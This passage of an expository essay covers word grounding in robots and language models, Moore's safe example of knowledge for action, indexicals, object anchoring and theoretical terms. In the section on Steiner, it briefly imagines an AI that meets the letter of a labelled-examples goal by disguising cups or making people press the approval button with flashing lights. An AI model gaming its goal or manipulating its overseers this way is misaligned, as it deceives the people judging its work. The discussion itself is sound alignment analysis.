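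Their program starts with no words for colours, shapes or positions. When a phrase contains a new word, the program adds it to its vocabulary and gives each object in the picture a probability of one half that the word applies to it. It then translates the phrase into logic and adds the result to the sentences it has already collected. To find the probability that an object is a circle, it takes the interpretations that make all these sentences true and calculates the fraction in which the object belongs to the set for "circle".

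Suppose a picture contains four shapes, and the teacher points at one and says "a square above both circles". The program has a rule that nothing is above itself, so the two circles must be among the other three shapes. Each of these is in two of the three possible pairs, so its probability of being a circle rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If there were only two other shapes, it would rise to 1. The program stores a conclusion as a training example only if its probability is high enough, and 2/3 is too low. It classifies new objects by comparing them with the most similar stored examples.

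The experiment used small computer-generated pictures, with seven words for shapes, six for colours and four for positions. Rubavicius and Lascarides compared the full program, IGRE, with two simpler versions. HEAD learned only from the words that described the object pointed at. EXIST used the whole phrase but replaced every quantifier with "a" and ignored "not". The test was to find the objects a new phrase referred to. In the table, precision is the share of the program's answers that were right, recall is the share of the right answers it found, and F1 combines the two.

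| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| EXIST | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| IGRE | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

IGRE had a statistically significant lead but still missed nine out of ten correct answers. It also recognised individual colours and shapes no better than the simpler versions. Rubavicius and Lascarides suspect that much of the gain came from using the logical words during the test itself. Given "both squares", the program can take the two most likely candidates and reject the rest, even if its concept of a square is poor.

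The simpler versions never received a counterexample, and in some runs they ended up applying every word to every object. This is the concept "anything" from the dax example, which no number of positive examples can rule out.

### A robot that meets a word for the first time

In *SECURE*, Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024) gave a similar program a robot arm and a task. A user might tell the robot to put the two Granny Smith apples in a basket when it has no concept of a Granny Smith. They call this *unawareness*, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. A robot that is unsure which apples are Granny Smiths can consider the possibilities and collect evidence, but one without the concept doesn't have those possibilities to consider.

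In SECURE, the program detects a gap in its vocabulary when it encounters a word it doesn't know. It adds a predicate for the word, assigns each object a starting probability that the word applies to it (one half, without other evidence), and recalculates its beliefs and plans. It allows new and old words to apply to the same object, since a Granny Smith is also an apple. A vision network represents each object as a list of numbers, and for each word the program keeps one average for objects the word applies to and another for objects it doesn't. To decide whether a word applies to a new object, the program checks which average is closer to the object's numbers.

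If the user points at an apple and says "the one granny smith", the program records that this apple is a Granny Smith and that every other object in view is not. A correction can be just as informative, but its meaning depends on what the robot has just done. The examples below come from the task "move every cube in front of a cylinder".

| The robot has just | The user points at an object and says | The program concludes |
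|---|---|---|
| picked that object up | "No. This is a cylinder." | it is a cylinder and not a cube |
| put a cube in front of that object | "No. This is a sphere." | it is a sphere and not a cylinder |
| announced that it has finished | "No. This is a cube." | it is a cube, and the task is unfinished |

In the first row, the program infers "not a cube" from the objection, because picking up a cube would have been correct. It does not need a general rule that cubes are never cylinders. If the task had been to move every *red* cube, the program could infer from the same correction only that the object was not both red and a cube.

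The robot can also ask questions before it acts, by saying "show me" followed by a phrase built from the words of the instruction. It weighs how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty against the effort the user would need to give it, which grows with the number of objects to point at and descriptive words to interpret. Rubavicius and colleagues compared SECURE with a version that could not ask questions and learned only from corrections, and with another that asked questions but drew no logical consequences from the answers.

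In simulation, each of the three versions worked through 60 episodes with coloured and patterned blocks. A computer program played the user, and each task allowed up to five attempts. Both versions that asked questions earned significantly more reward than the one that relied on corrections. SECURE's score for matching words to objects was on average 5% better than the score of the version without logic and 10% better than that of the corrections-only version. The experimenters then gave the robots a false starting belief that each texture word probably applied to every object. The version without logic did worse, while SECURE matched words to objects about as well as before. The opposite bias, that the texture words probably applied to nothing, removed the difference between these two versions, because much of the information the logic adds is that a word does *not* apply to something, which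 this bias already assumed.

The physical experiment used a robot arm, a basket and five varieties of apple. Each of the four arrangements had exactly two Granny Smiths, and the experimenters ran the arrangements in all 24 possible orders. A completed task earned one point, and questions and corrections reduced the score.

| Version | Final reward | Cost of questions and corrections | Word-matching score (F1) |
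|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 | 7.70 | 50.5% |
| Questions without logic | −3.45 | 7.45 | 45.1% |
| SECURE | 0.47 | 3.63 | 51.6% |

Reward and cost add up to about four points in every row, so all three versions seem to have filled the basket in the end, but SECURE did so at about half the cost. It recognised Granny Smiths only slightly better than the corrections-only version, a difference well within the margin of error. Its cost was lower because it usually asked "show me the two granny smiths", and the answer identified exactly the two apples it had to pick up. The version without logic often asked for "a granny smith" and then picked wrong fruit. Rubavicius and colleagues report that after several such questions SECURE could identify the apples for itself. But a cost of 3.63 over four tasks is nearly one question per task, so this experiment is better evidence for asking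 good questions than for learning a lasting concept.

Unlike Shakey, SECURE added a predicate that no programmer had supplied. People still supplied the quantifiers and spatial relations, and the robot can learn a new word only if the vision network's numbers differ between the things the word applies to and the things it doesn't. The Edinburgh programs also assume that the object a user means by a gesture is already known. In practice, people point in a rough direction, often at several things at once. Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, review earlier experiments in which a robot interpreted instructions more reliably if it considered the distance of a pointing gesture or the direction of the speaker's gaze. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026) calls models that process live sound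 and video promising, because they could revise what a phrase refers to as the scene changes. The robot would also have to turn its camera to see what the speaker sees.

### Labelled photographs as pointing

Labeling a photograph "cup" teaches a word much as pointing at a cup does, and a training set can contain a million such photographs. Captions can also teach words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a method in which a vision-language model learns to predict whether a picture and a caption belong together, and so comes to give related pictures and texts similar lists of numbers. But a large training set can leave the same ambiguities as a single gesture. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, points out that an image classifier may treat the grass in the background as an important part of being a dog.

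Steiner has a deeper objection. He considers an AI that has built a detailed world model by observation. People show it a few labelled examples of what they want, and it tries to bring about more of whatever the examples have in common. But the true explanation of the examples is that humans picked them.

In the cup example, we can describe the training photographs as showing cups or as showing things that somebody labelled "cup". The second description fits the data better because it covers the labelling mistakes. If a tired worker labelled a small vase "cup", only the concept of a thing that people label "cup" fits that photograph. The difference hardly matters for a robot that sorts crockery, but it could matter a great deal for a robot with the cup rule. If that robot paints a tumbler on the floor to look like a vase, there is still a cup on the floor, but nobody would label it as one.

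More photographs don't solve this, since each new label fits the second concept by definition. Restricting the robot's concepts does, at least for a simple robot. SECURE's classifier receives only an object's appearance, so it cannot form the concept of a thing that the user would point at, just as the robot with 48 concepts could not consider "undetached part of a cube". But a household robot needs a world model that includes people, and once that model covers how people label photographs, the robot can form the unwanted concept. Steiner objects that relying on the restriction amounts to hoping the AI isn't smart enough to find the true explanation. A classifier restricted to appearances also mistakes a convincing plastic apple for a real one.

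A teacher can also withdraw a label, for example by saying "I called this a cup yesterday, but it's a vase". This rules out the meaning "whatever somebody labelled 'cup' at the time", but not "whatever people would call a cup after a careful look". The second meaning may be close enough to the intended one for crockery. It is much less safe when the AI can influence people's judgement, or when its goal concerns objects that nobody can inspect. Steiner imagines examples that persuade people to select them even though they aren't good, and in the extreme case a series of flashing lights that makes a person press the button.

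Steiner's preferred reply is to have the AI reason about what people mean by their examples. The worker labelled the photograph because there was a cup in front of the camera. The label is evidence of the cup, and the act of labelling is how that evidence came about. SECURE takes a small step in this direction when it interprets "No" as an objection to a particular action and works out why the user objected. In general, though, a chain of causes leads from the cup to the label, including the light that reached the camera, the picture on the worker's screen and the worker's belief that the picture showed a cup. The label could be about any of these, and almost every photograph fits them all. A learner can select the cup only if it already has some idea of what people usually talk about. This is the most promising of the four replies, but the learner must still meet the requirement that Wittgenstein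 described.

### Words learned from text alone

A language model trained only on text learns words without anyone pointing at objects, and researchers disagree about whether its words refer to things in the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that they do not, using a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages but, in Bender and Koller's view, cannot learn what the messages mean because it never sees the world the two people are writing about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

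Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the causal account of reference to address the question in their title, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Their example is a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though he has never had any contact with Peano and his only substantive belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to Peano through other speakers. The words in a model's training text have such histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think it depends on whether the model counts as part of a community of speakers.

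Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a history is not enough without an intention. Suppose Sita believes that a flying mammal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant. Borrowed names also depend on intention. Saul Kripke, who developed the causal account, wrote that somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. To borrow the reference, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention, because its training only rewards it for predicting the next fragment of text. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection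 and replied that the intention would have to be very slight, perhaps just a general one to take part in a linguistic community, and that they knew of no clear argument that models lack it.

The word "bat" has the same representation when it enters a model whether the text is about mammals or cricket, but later stages of processing adjust that representation to the context. One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's supporting arguments is therefore weak, because they claim that the model encodes the word in the same way in both cases. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. This undermines the claim that nothing inside a model could separate the two senses of "bat", though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

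Rhee takes a position between the two sides. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how that person uses the word, such as whether they distinguish Paris from other places, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Training on text turns traces of this practice into stable numerical relations inside the model. The model's words may therefore refer, but only derivatively, depending on the people who wrote the text. Rhee cites studies that found internal features corresponding to particular entities, and calls this evidence indirect. *The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further and claims that some text-only models can meet the conditions for reference, especially after further training on human feedback. It adds that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) is more sceptical about text-only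 models, but agrees that images would give a model only indirect access to the world.

Another defence holds that meaning may not require reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Piantadosi and Hill the view that the meaning of a word like "justice" or "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. This works better for "prime number" than for the name of a particular tumbler, because the permutation argument shows that relations among words stay the same when two objects trade places. Text can still convey a lot about how things look. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people born blind mostly agree with sighted people about what animals look like, though not about their colour.

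Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated how much an utterance leaves out. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables, and measure uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after a listener has received the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

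The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. If there are n possible meanings, a listener who has only the utterance recovers the right one with a probability p that satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose a person in a house with four cups says "bring me the cup", all four are equally likely, and a glance at the speaker's finger would settle the matter. Then n is 4 and H(M | U) is 2 bits, all of which the context could resolve. The inequality holds only for p = 1/4, which is the success rate of a random guess. No amount of training on text would improve it.

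This is a strong result about pointing, but it doesn't settle the dispute about reference, because it concerns what the speaker intended and applies equally to a person who finds the request on a slip of paper. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, so a model that has read the whole exchange has more information than the last sentence provides. They also note that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone.

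The causal account of reference doesn't give a robot a way to identify the things a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen use Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech. The speaker's word "elm" still refers to elms, because others in the community can tell the two apart. But if we sent that speaker into a wood to fetch an elm branch, someone would have to go along and point out an elm. The robot in the apple experiment had a similar problem. When the experimenters gave its vision software the phrase "granny smith apple", the software located every apple on the table but could not reliably tell which two were Granny Smiths.

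## Opening a safe: knowing which thing a term names before acting

John is standing in front of a locked safe. He can turn the dial, and he knows that dialling the combination would open the safe, but he doesn't know the combination. His plan, "dial the combination of the safe", is correct, but he cannot carry it out. The phrase "the combination of the safe" refers to something, but John, like the speaker sent to fetch an elm branch, cannot identify what it refers to.

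In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980), the computer scientist Robert Moore used the example of opening a safe to work out what an agent has to know before it can act. Planning programs such as STRIPS were built on the assumption that an agent can bring about a result if it is physically able to perform an action that produces it. A programmer could add "the robot knows the combination" to the preconditions of dialling, but would then need separate conditions for telephoning, which requires knowing a number, and for pushing a box, which requires knowing a location. To cover all these cases with one principle, Moore proposed that an agent can achieve a goal by an action only if it knows which action that is.

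John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had noticed the problem in 1969. They suggested that a person can always dial *his idea of* the combination, and can open the safe if that idea is right. Moore thought this condition was too weak. If the combination is 11-22-33, anyone who understands dials is able to dial 11-22-33 and open the safe, so by that reasoning a stranger can open it just as the owner can.

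### Three candidate combinations

Moore's own account uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. John knows a sentence if it is true in every world compatible with what he knows. If he has narrowed the combination to three candidates, there are three kinds of world to consider, and World 1 is the actual one.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "the combination of the safe" refers to | 11-22-33 | 14-7-29 | 30-5-18 |
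| What "11-22-33" refers to | 11-22-33 | 11-22-33 | 11-22-33 |
| Result of dialling the combination of the safe | open | open | open |
| Result of dialling 11-22-33 | open | shut | shut |

The third row is the same all the way across, so John knows that dialling the combination would open the safe. But no single number opens it in all three worlds. In logic, the difference depends on whether the quantifier comes inside or outside the knowledge:

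Know(John, ∃x (Comb(safe) = x))

∃x Know(John, Comb(safe) = x)

The first sentence means that John knows the safe has some combination, and it is true. The second means that there is a particular number that John knows to be the combination, and it is false.

A term like "11-22-33", which refers to the same thing in every possible world, is a *rigid designator*, an expression Moore took from Saul Kripke. "The combination of the safe" is not one. Moore uses telephone numbers to show why this matters. If John knows that Bill's number is 321-1234, he knows what Bill's number is. If he knows only that Bill's number is the same as Mary's, he also knows a true equation, but he cannot ring either of them.

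Moore can now define what it is for an agent A to be able to achieve a goal P by a simple action:

Can(A, act, P) ↔ ∃x Know(A, x = act ∧ Res(Do(A, act), P))

"Res(Do(A, act), P)" means that A could perform the action and that P would then be true. The agent therefore has to know which action the description stands for and that this action would work. "Dial the combination of the safe" stands for a different action in each of the three worlds, so John doesn't know which action it is, although he knows that dialing the combination would work.

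Moore's definition of dialling doesn't mention knowledge. He assumes that anyone who knows which number to dial, and on which safe, knows what to do. Putting one block on another is different, because an agent can know which blocks to use without knowing where they are. He defines that action as a series of smaller ones, the first of which moves the hand to the block's location, and it follows from this definition that the agent must know the location. He treats skills such as playing the piano as physical preconditions, because an expert on piano technique who has never practised has the relevant knowledge but still can't play.

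### Reading the note

John finds a piece of paper and knows that the safe's combination is written on it. He doesn't yet know the combination, because the paper has a different number on it in each of the three worlds. Reading the paper rules out every world where the number on it differs from the one he sees. In World 1 he sees 11-22-33, which rules out Worlds 2 and 3. The same number now opens the safe in every remaining world, so John can dial it.

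John can also work out in advance that this will happen. Moore's rule for a two-step plan is that the agent must know what the first step is, and know that after taking it he will be able to achieve the goal by the second. Whichever of the three worlds is actual, reading the paper would leave John with a single combination. So he can carry out the plan "read the paper, then dial the combination of the safe" from the start, even though he can't yet say which number he will dial. The plan works because the paper has a number on it. If it had the words "same as the office safe" instead, reading it would rule out none of the three worlds unless John knew the combination of the office safe.

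Without the paper, John could try a combination. Moore proves that if John knows the safe is locked and dials a candidate, he will then know whether it was the right one, because he knows what he dialled, sees whether the door opens, and understands how one depends on the other. Each failure rules out one possible world, so he would need at most three attempts. By the same reasoning, John counts as able to open a safe he knows nothing about, because Moore's definition ignores how long the attempts would take. Three numbers on a dial with a hundred positions give a million combinations, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take nearly four months without a break.

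Moore carried out these proofs by hand, following the rules of a program he had designed but not yet built. A more serious limit for a robot is that most objects, unlike numbers, have no standard names. Moore mentions a man who picks up an unusual rock and puts it in his pocket. The man knows what is in his pocket, but no word in his language is a standard name for that rock. Moore's formula allows for such knowledge, but he left it to philosophers to say what it consists of.

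### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he circled the counter, and eventually he realised he was the one making the mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his own trolley.

His behaviour changed because he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". Perry tries replacing "I" with other terms for himself. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". Likewise, if he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he would still have needed to believe that *he* was that philosopher. And if he had shaved that morning and forgotten,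 the description would have fitted nobody, while "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

Even seeing the right man isn't enough for Perry to act correctly. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees a shopper with a leaking sack and doesn't recognise himself. He correctly believes of John Perry that this man is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch the shopper instead of checking his own sack.

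*Indexicals* are words like "I", "now", "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. A professor who knows all day that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. A lost hiker who wrote the guidebook to the area knows which trail leads out from Gilmore Lake, but he sets off only when he decides that *this* is the trail and *that* is the lake. Two lost campers could agree about every sentence in his guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

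Perry concluded that we have to separate what a person believes from the state the person is in. People who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each believe something about themselves, so their beliefs differ. But they are all in the same kind of state, and that state explains why each of them checks their own trolley.

This is a problem for Moore's definition. He required the term for the agent to be a rigid designator, to guarantee that the agent knows *he* is the one who can achieve the goal, but a rigid designator doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the safe also has a fingerprint reader that accepts only John's thumb, and that John, who has lost his memory, is in the room with the number in his hand. He knows that the safe would open if John dialled 11-22-33. "John" refers to the same man in every world he considers, so the formula counts him as able to open the safe. But he doesn't know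 that he is John, so he waits for John to arrive. Perry had considered a condition of this kind from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, whose earlier work Moore had followed. Perry argued that it could not supply what "I" contributes.

Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque repaired the logic in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995). The alternatives an agent considers are worlds in Moore's system, but in theirs each alternative also specifies a person and a time in the world, so an agent can be unsure who he is, or what time it is, without being unsure about anything else. When John has lost his memory, one alternative is that he is John, and another, in the same world, is that he is somebody else and the thumbprint reader rejects him. He therefore doesn't know that he can open the safe.

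Lespérance and Levesque's system also requires an agent to know less in other cases. A robot might not know which of two identical corridors it is in, but know that a cup is one metre in front of it. It doesn't know where the cup is on the map of the building, so by Moore's definition of moving a block it wouldn't know where to put its hand. Their system lets the robot act on the cup's position relative to itself, which is the same in both corridors.

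### Acting without an "I"

Not everyone accepts that action needs indexical thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever grant that an "I" thought stops the shopper, but deny that every explanation of an action has to include one. A reply to José Luis Bermúdez in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding 'I'* describes a man named Herman who sees his daughter in danger and acts without first representing himself as the person who should.

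According to Morgan (2023), the sceptics can also treat cases like the shopper's as examples of a general fact about terms, that swapping one for another with the same referent can ruin an explanation of what somebody did. John's safe is such a case. "He believed that 11-22-33 would open it" explains why he dialled 11-22-33, and "he believed that the combination would open it" doesn't, although neither sentence involves an "I" thought. But John needs to learn that the combination is 11-22-33, an equation anybody could write down, while the shopper needs to learn an equation with "I" on one side.

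Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that many critics had misread him. He had meant that an indexical can be essential for *conveying* something. When Jane dashes out of her office saying "the meeting starts now", her colleague Fred can work out why she left, but he couldn't if she had said "the meeting starts at noon". Perry had not claimed that Jane needs a word like "now" in her head. Someone who sees a full mug of beer in front of him gets information about his own surroundings, and reaching out brings the mug to his own lips. The same movement works for anyone with arms in a similar position.

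Perry and the sceptics nearly agree on this point. Much of the time, a robot is more like Herman than like the shopper, because its motor commands turn its own wheels whether or not it has a symbol for itself. It faces the shopper's problem when it receives information in the third person. If a building's computer reports that Robot 7 is leaking oil, each robot in the corridor has to work out whether it is Robot 7. An engineer can solve this with a stored setting that links "Robot 7" to the machine it is installed in, but not by adding further descriptions of Robot 7. A clock does the same for "now". The rule about glass cups mentions nine o'clock, and the robot cannot follow it without some way to tell when it is nine.

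### The block I'm pushing

In *Pengi* (1987), Phil Agre and David Chapman argued that people continually decide what to do now, and that this improvisation is more basic than following plans. They built a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. The program represented nearly everything from the agent's own point of view. Its play looked planned, though it had no explicit model of the game's world.

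A conventional program would give each object a fixed name and store its coordinates. *Situated Activity*, a set of Hampshire College course notes, contrasts entries like "block-213 is next to bee-23" with Pengi's representations, such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" or "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". These representations are *deictic*, which means they pick out a thing by where it is relative to the agent and by its part in what the agent is doing. When the penguin starts pushing a different block, "the-block-I'm-pushing" refers to that block instead.

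This saves a lot of work. With a rule that has variables, such as "if block b is next to me and bee e is behind b, kick b", the program has to check every pairing of a block with a bee. For 40 blocks and 5 bees, that is 200 pairings. The deictic version refers to only one block and one bee, and whatever finds them in the scene has already chosen them. The program also doesn't have to keep a list of coordinates up to date, a task that gave Shakey's designers a lot of trouble.

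The drawback is that the program loses track of which object is which. If "the-block-I'm-pushing" applied to one block a minute ago and applies to another now, the representation doesn't record that they are different blocks. This doesn't matter in the game, because any block will crush a bee. It wouldn't matter for the cup rule either, which covers every glass cup alike, and a robot could clear the floor with little more than "the-cup-in-front-of-my-gripper". But a person who says "bring me the cup I used this morning" wants one particular cup, and the robot may have to find it in another room among others that look the same. With a fixed name for that cup, the robot can store information about it in the morning and use it in the evening.

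Chapman later defended the approach in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Matthew Ginsberg had criticized "universal plans", an alternative to planning, and thought Pengi shared their faults. Chapman held that plans are not necessary for activity and not always useful. In the case of the morning's cup, though, the robot lacks a memory of one particular object, and it could need that memory with or without a plan.

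### A cup that leaves the camera's view

A robot that uses fixed names has to anchor them to their objects. Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti, who began publishing on anchoring around 2000, divided the work into three operations: *find*, *track* and *reacquire*. They call the link between a name and its object an anchor. It consists of the symbol, the part of the current sensor data that belongs to the object, and a stored estimate of the object's properties.

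For example, Anna might point out a blue tumbler as hers, and the robot name it CUP-1.

| What the camera shows | Operation | What happens to CUP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| One blue tumbler on the table | find | The program looks for an image region that fits "blue tumbler", attaches the name to it, and stores its colour, height and position |
| The same tumbler, from a changing angle as the robot drives | track | In each new image, the program predicts where the tumbler should appear, matches the nearest suitable region and updates the stored position |
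| An open fridge door, with the table hidden behind it | none | The name has no image region, but the program keeps the stored properties and the position where it expects the tumbler |
| A blue tumbler on the table, 30 centimetres from the expected position | reacquire | Colour and height match, and position doesn't |

In the last row, somebody may have moved Anna's tumbler, or put it in the dishwasher and left a second one on the table. The description "blue tumbler" fits either case, and so would any longer description based on features the two tumblers share. A program that always accepts the nearest match will attach CUP-1 to whichever tumbler is there, as Shakey did when it gave an unfamiliar box an old box's name, while a program that never accepts a match after a gap will fill its memory with duplicate names for cups it has already seen.

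In Moore's terms, two worlds are now compatible with what the robot knows, and "Anna's cup" refers to a different tumbler in each. The robot can act safely when the name refers to the same tumbler in both worlds, or when it has ruled one of them out. It could look for a chip it noticed earlier in the rim, check the dishwasher, or ask Anna. Each of these would identify the cup, as the piece of paper identified the safe's combination. The robot can't use the chip if it never looked closely at the rim, so a robot that expects to lose sight of a cup has reason to inspect it beforehand.

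### Names, features and registers in GLAIR

GLAIR, a design for robots and simulated agents from the State University of New York at Buffalo, combines fixed names with a few indexical ones. *The GLAIR Cognitive Architecture* (Shapiro and Bona, 2009) describes three layers. The top layer holds beliefs and plans as logical expressions, the bottom layer controls the motors and sensors, and the middle layer links the two. GLAIR's designers call every agent they build with it Cassie.

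A list of feature values links each symbol to the senses. One version of Cassie used two features, colour and shape. Its symbol for *blue* was linked to a list with only the colour filled in, and its symbol for *people* to a list with only the shape filled in. To recognise a particular person, Cassie combines the lists for everything it believes about that person into one complete list, then stores the result with the person's symbol so that it needn't repeat the reasoning. When told to go to Bill, it looks up Bill's list and drives to something in the room that matches.

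Shapiro and Bona acknowledge that if two people match, Cassie needs some way to tell them apart or may be unable to identify which one it is looking at. With two features, this could happen often. Adding features makes it rarer but can't rule it out, because a list of features is a description and more than one person can fit it. The list also doesn't help Cassie track Bill across the room, which is the part of anchoring that depends on his history rather than his looks.

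GLAIR handles "I", "you" and "now" with *registers* instead of descriptions. These are storage places in the middle layer, each with a fixed job. One holds Cassie's symbol for itself, another its symbol for whoever it is talking to, and a third its symbol for the current time. Whenever Cassie acts or notices a change, the program puts a new symbol in the NOW register and adds a belief that the old time came before the new one. These registers meet the need that Perry identified. Cassie can hold any number of beliefs about an agent called Cassie, and the first register makes them beliefs about the machine whose motors Cassie controls.

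A GLAIR delivery agent in a simulated building also collected information it lacked. After each step forward it could tell whether it was facing a room, a blank wall or more corridor, but not which room it was facing. If it needed to know where it was, it could perform a separate action that read the number on the door.

### Rosie asks which one

People often refer to things in ways that no list of features could identify. In *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Real-World Cognitive Agents*, Mohan, Mininger and Laird (2013) present a program that looks elsewhere for the missing information and asks a person if it still cannot tell which thing is meant. They demonstrated it on Rosie, a robot arm that moves foam blocks on a table with four marked places, called the pantry, the stove, the table and the garbage. Rosie can also open the pantry or turn on the stove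 in simulation.

When Rosie is told to move the red cylinder to the right of the blue triangle, it first looks up each describing word in its memory. "Red" maps to a class in its colour classifier and "cylinder" to a class in its shape classifier. Rosie then collects every object in view that belongs to both classes. It does the same for the triangle, looks up "right of" as a spatial relation and "move" as a task with a goal, and combines the results. If each phrase matches exactly one object, the instruction is complete and the arm can start.

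An instruction like "open it" leaves far more possibilities, and Rosie has two ways to reduce them. It can use the conversation and the scene, because people tend to say "it" for the thing that already has everyone's attention and "this" for something a little less prominent, perhaps because somebody has just pointed at it. It can also drop any reading it couldn't carry out. Of the objects and places on the table, only the pantry and the stove can open. If both are still possible, Rosie asks about the phrase that has more than one candidate, and the instructor can answer by clicking on an object in the camera picture.

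Rosie's question serves the same purpose as John's piece of paper and the request to see "the two granny smiths" in the apple experiment. Mohan and colleagues also have Rosie ask when a phrase has *no* candidates, but then it requests an example, on the assumption that it hasn't learned what the words mean. That assumption is reasonable on a small table where all the blocks are in view. It would often be wrong in a house, where a robot that finds no blue tumbler on the table may know what the words mean and need to look in the dishwasher.

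## Terms for what cannot be pointed at: Newman's objection and a model of planetary orbits

When Rosie asks what "it" means, somebody can click on the pantry, because the pantry is in the camera picture. Suppose the family now gives its household robot another rule, never to grip a glass cup with more than ten newtons of force. Nobody can click on the force, because a person can point only at the effects of a force, such as a cracked cup, a squashed sponge or the needle's position on a spring scale.

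"Force", "mass", "electron" and "gene" are *theoretical terms*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives two definitions. Under the first, a term is theoretical if it refers to something people cannot perceive with their unaided senses. Under the second, it is theoretical if its meaning comes from the laws of a theory. In 1971 the philosopher Joseph Sneed made the second definition more exact: a term is theoretical if every method of measuring the thing it refers to relies on one of the theory's own laws. Distance is non-theoretical in mechanics because a ruler works without Newton's laws, but force is theoretical. A spring scale, for example, measures force only if the spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, which is itself a law about forces. Checking that law would require knowing the forces, which we can't measure without it.

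### A theory of mass for four objects

A small theory shows how laws can give a word its meaning. Take a plate, a mug, a tumbler and a spoon, no two of them equally heavy, and a balance with two pans. "Sinks(x, y)" means that somebody has put x and y on opposite pans and the pan with x went down, which anyone can see. "M(x, y)" is the new term, which we would like to mean "x is more massive than y". The theory has four laws:

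1. ∀x ¬M(x, x)
2. ∀x ∀y ∀z ((M(x, y) ∧ M(y, z)) → M(x, z))
3. ∀x ∀y (x ≠ y → (M(x, y) ∨ M(y, x)))
4. ∀x ∀y (Sinks(x, y) → M(x, y))

Laws 1 to 3 make M a *strict linear order*, meaning it puts the objects in a single line with no ties. Law 4 connects this order to the balance. Together, the laws predict, for example, that if the mug sinks against the tumbler and the tumbler sinks against the spoon, the spoon will not sink against the mug, because the mug would then be more massive than itself.

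In 1929 Frank Ramsey proposed a way to state a theory like this without its theoretical terms. We replace each of them with a variable and put "there is" in front. The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*:

∃X (X is a strict linear order of the four objects ∧ ∀x ∀y (Sinks(x, y) → X(x, y)))

In words, there is a relation that puts the four objects in a line, with every object that sank ahead of the one it sank against. The sentence doesn't mention mass, but it has the same observable consequences as the four laws. Ramsey compared a theory's individual statements to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story.

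Anyone who wants to use the word "massive" in a rule has to reintroduce it. Rudolf Carnap did this with a conditional now called the *Carnap sentence*: if the Ramsey sentence is true, so are the four laws. In other words, if any relation meets the theory's requirements, M does. Carnap thought the Ramsey sentence contained all the theory's claims about the world and the conditional only explained the new word. He accepted that several relations might meet the requirements, and that the word would then have several permissible interpretations.

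David Lewis did not accept this. In 1970 he defined a theoretical term by its *unique role*:

M = the relation X such that X is a strict linear order of the four objects and ∀x ∀y (Sinks(x, y) → X(x, y))

If exactly one relation fits, M names it. If none or more than one fits, M names nothing. The detective introduced the name "Jack the Ripper" in the same way.

### Twenty-four orders

Now suppose the balance is broken, so we have only laws 1 to 3. Their Ramsey sentence is "some relation puts the plate, the mug, the tumbler and the spoon in a line". This is not a discovery about the four objects, although it sounds like one.

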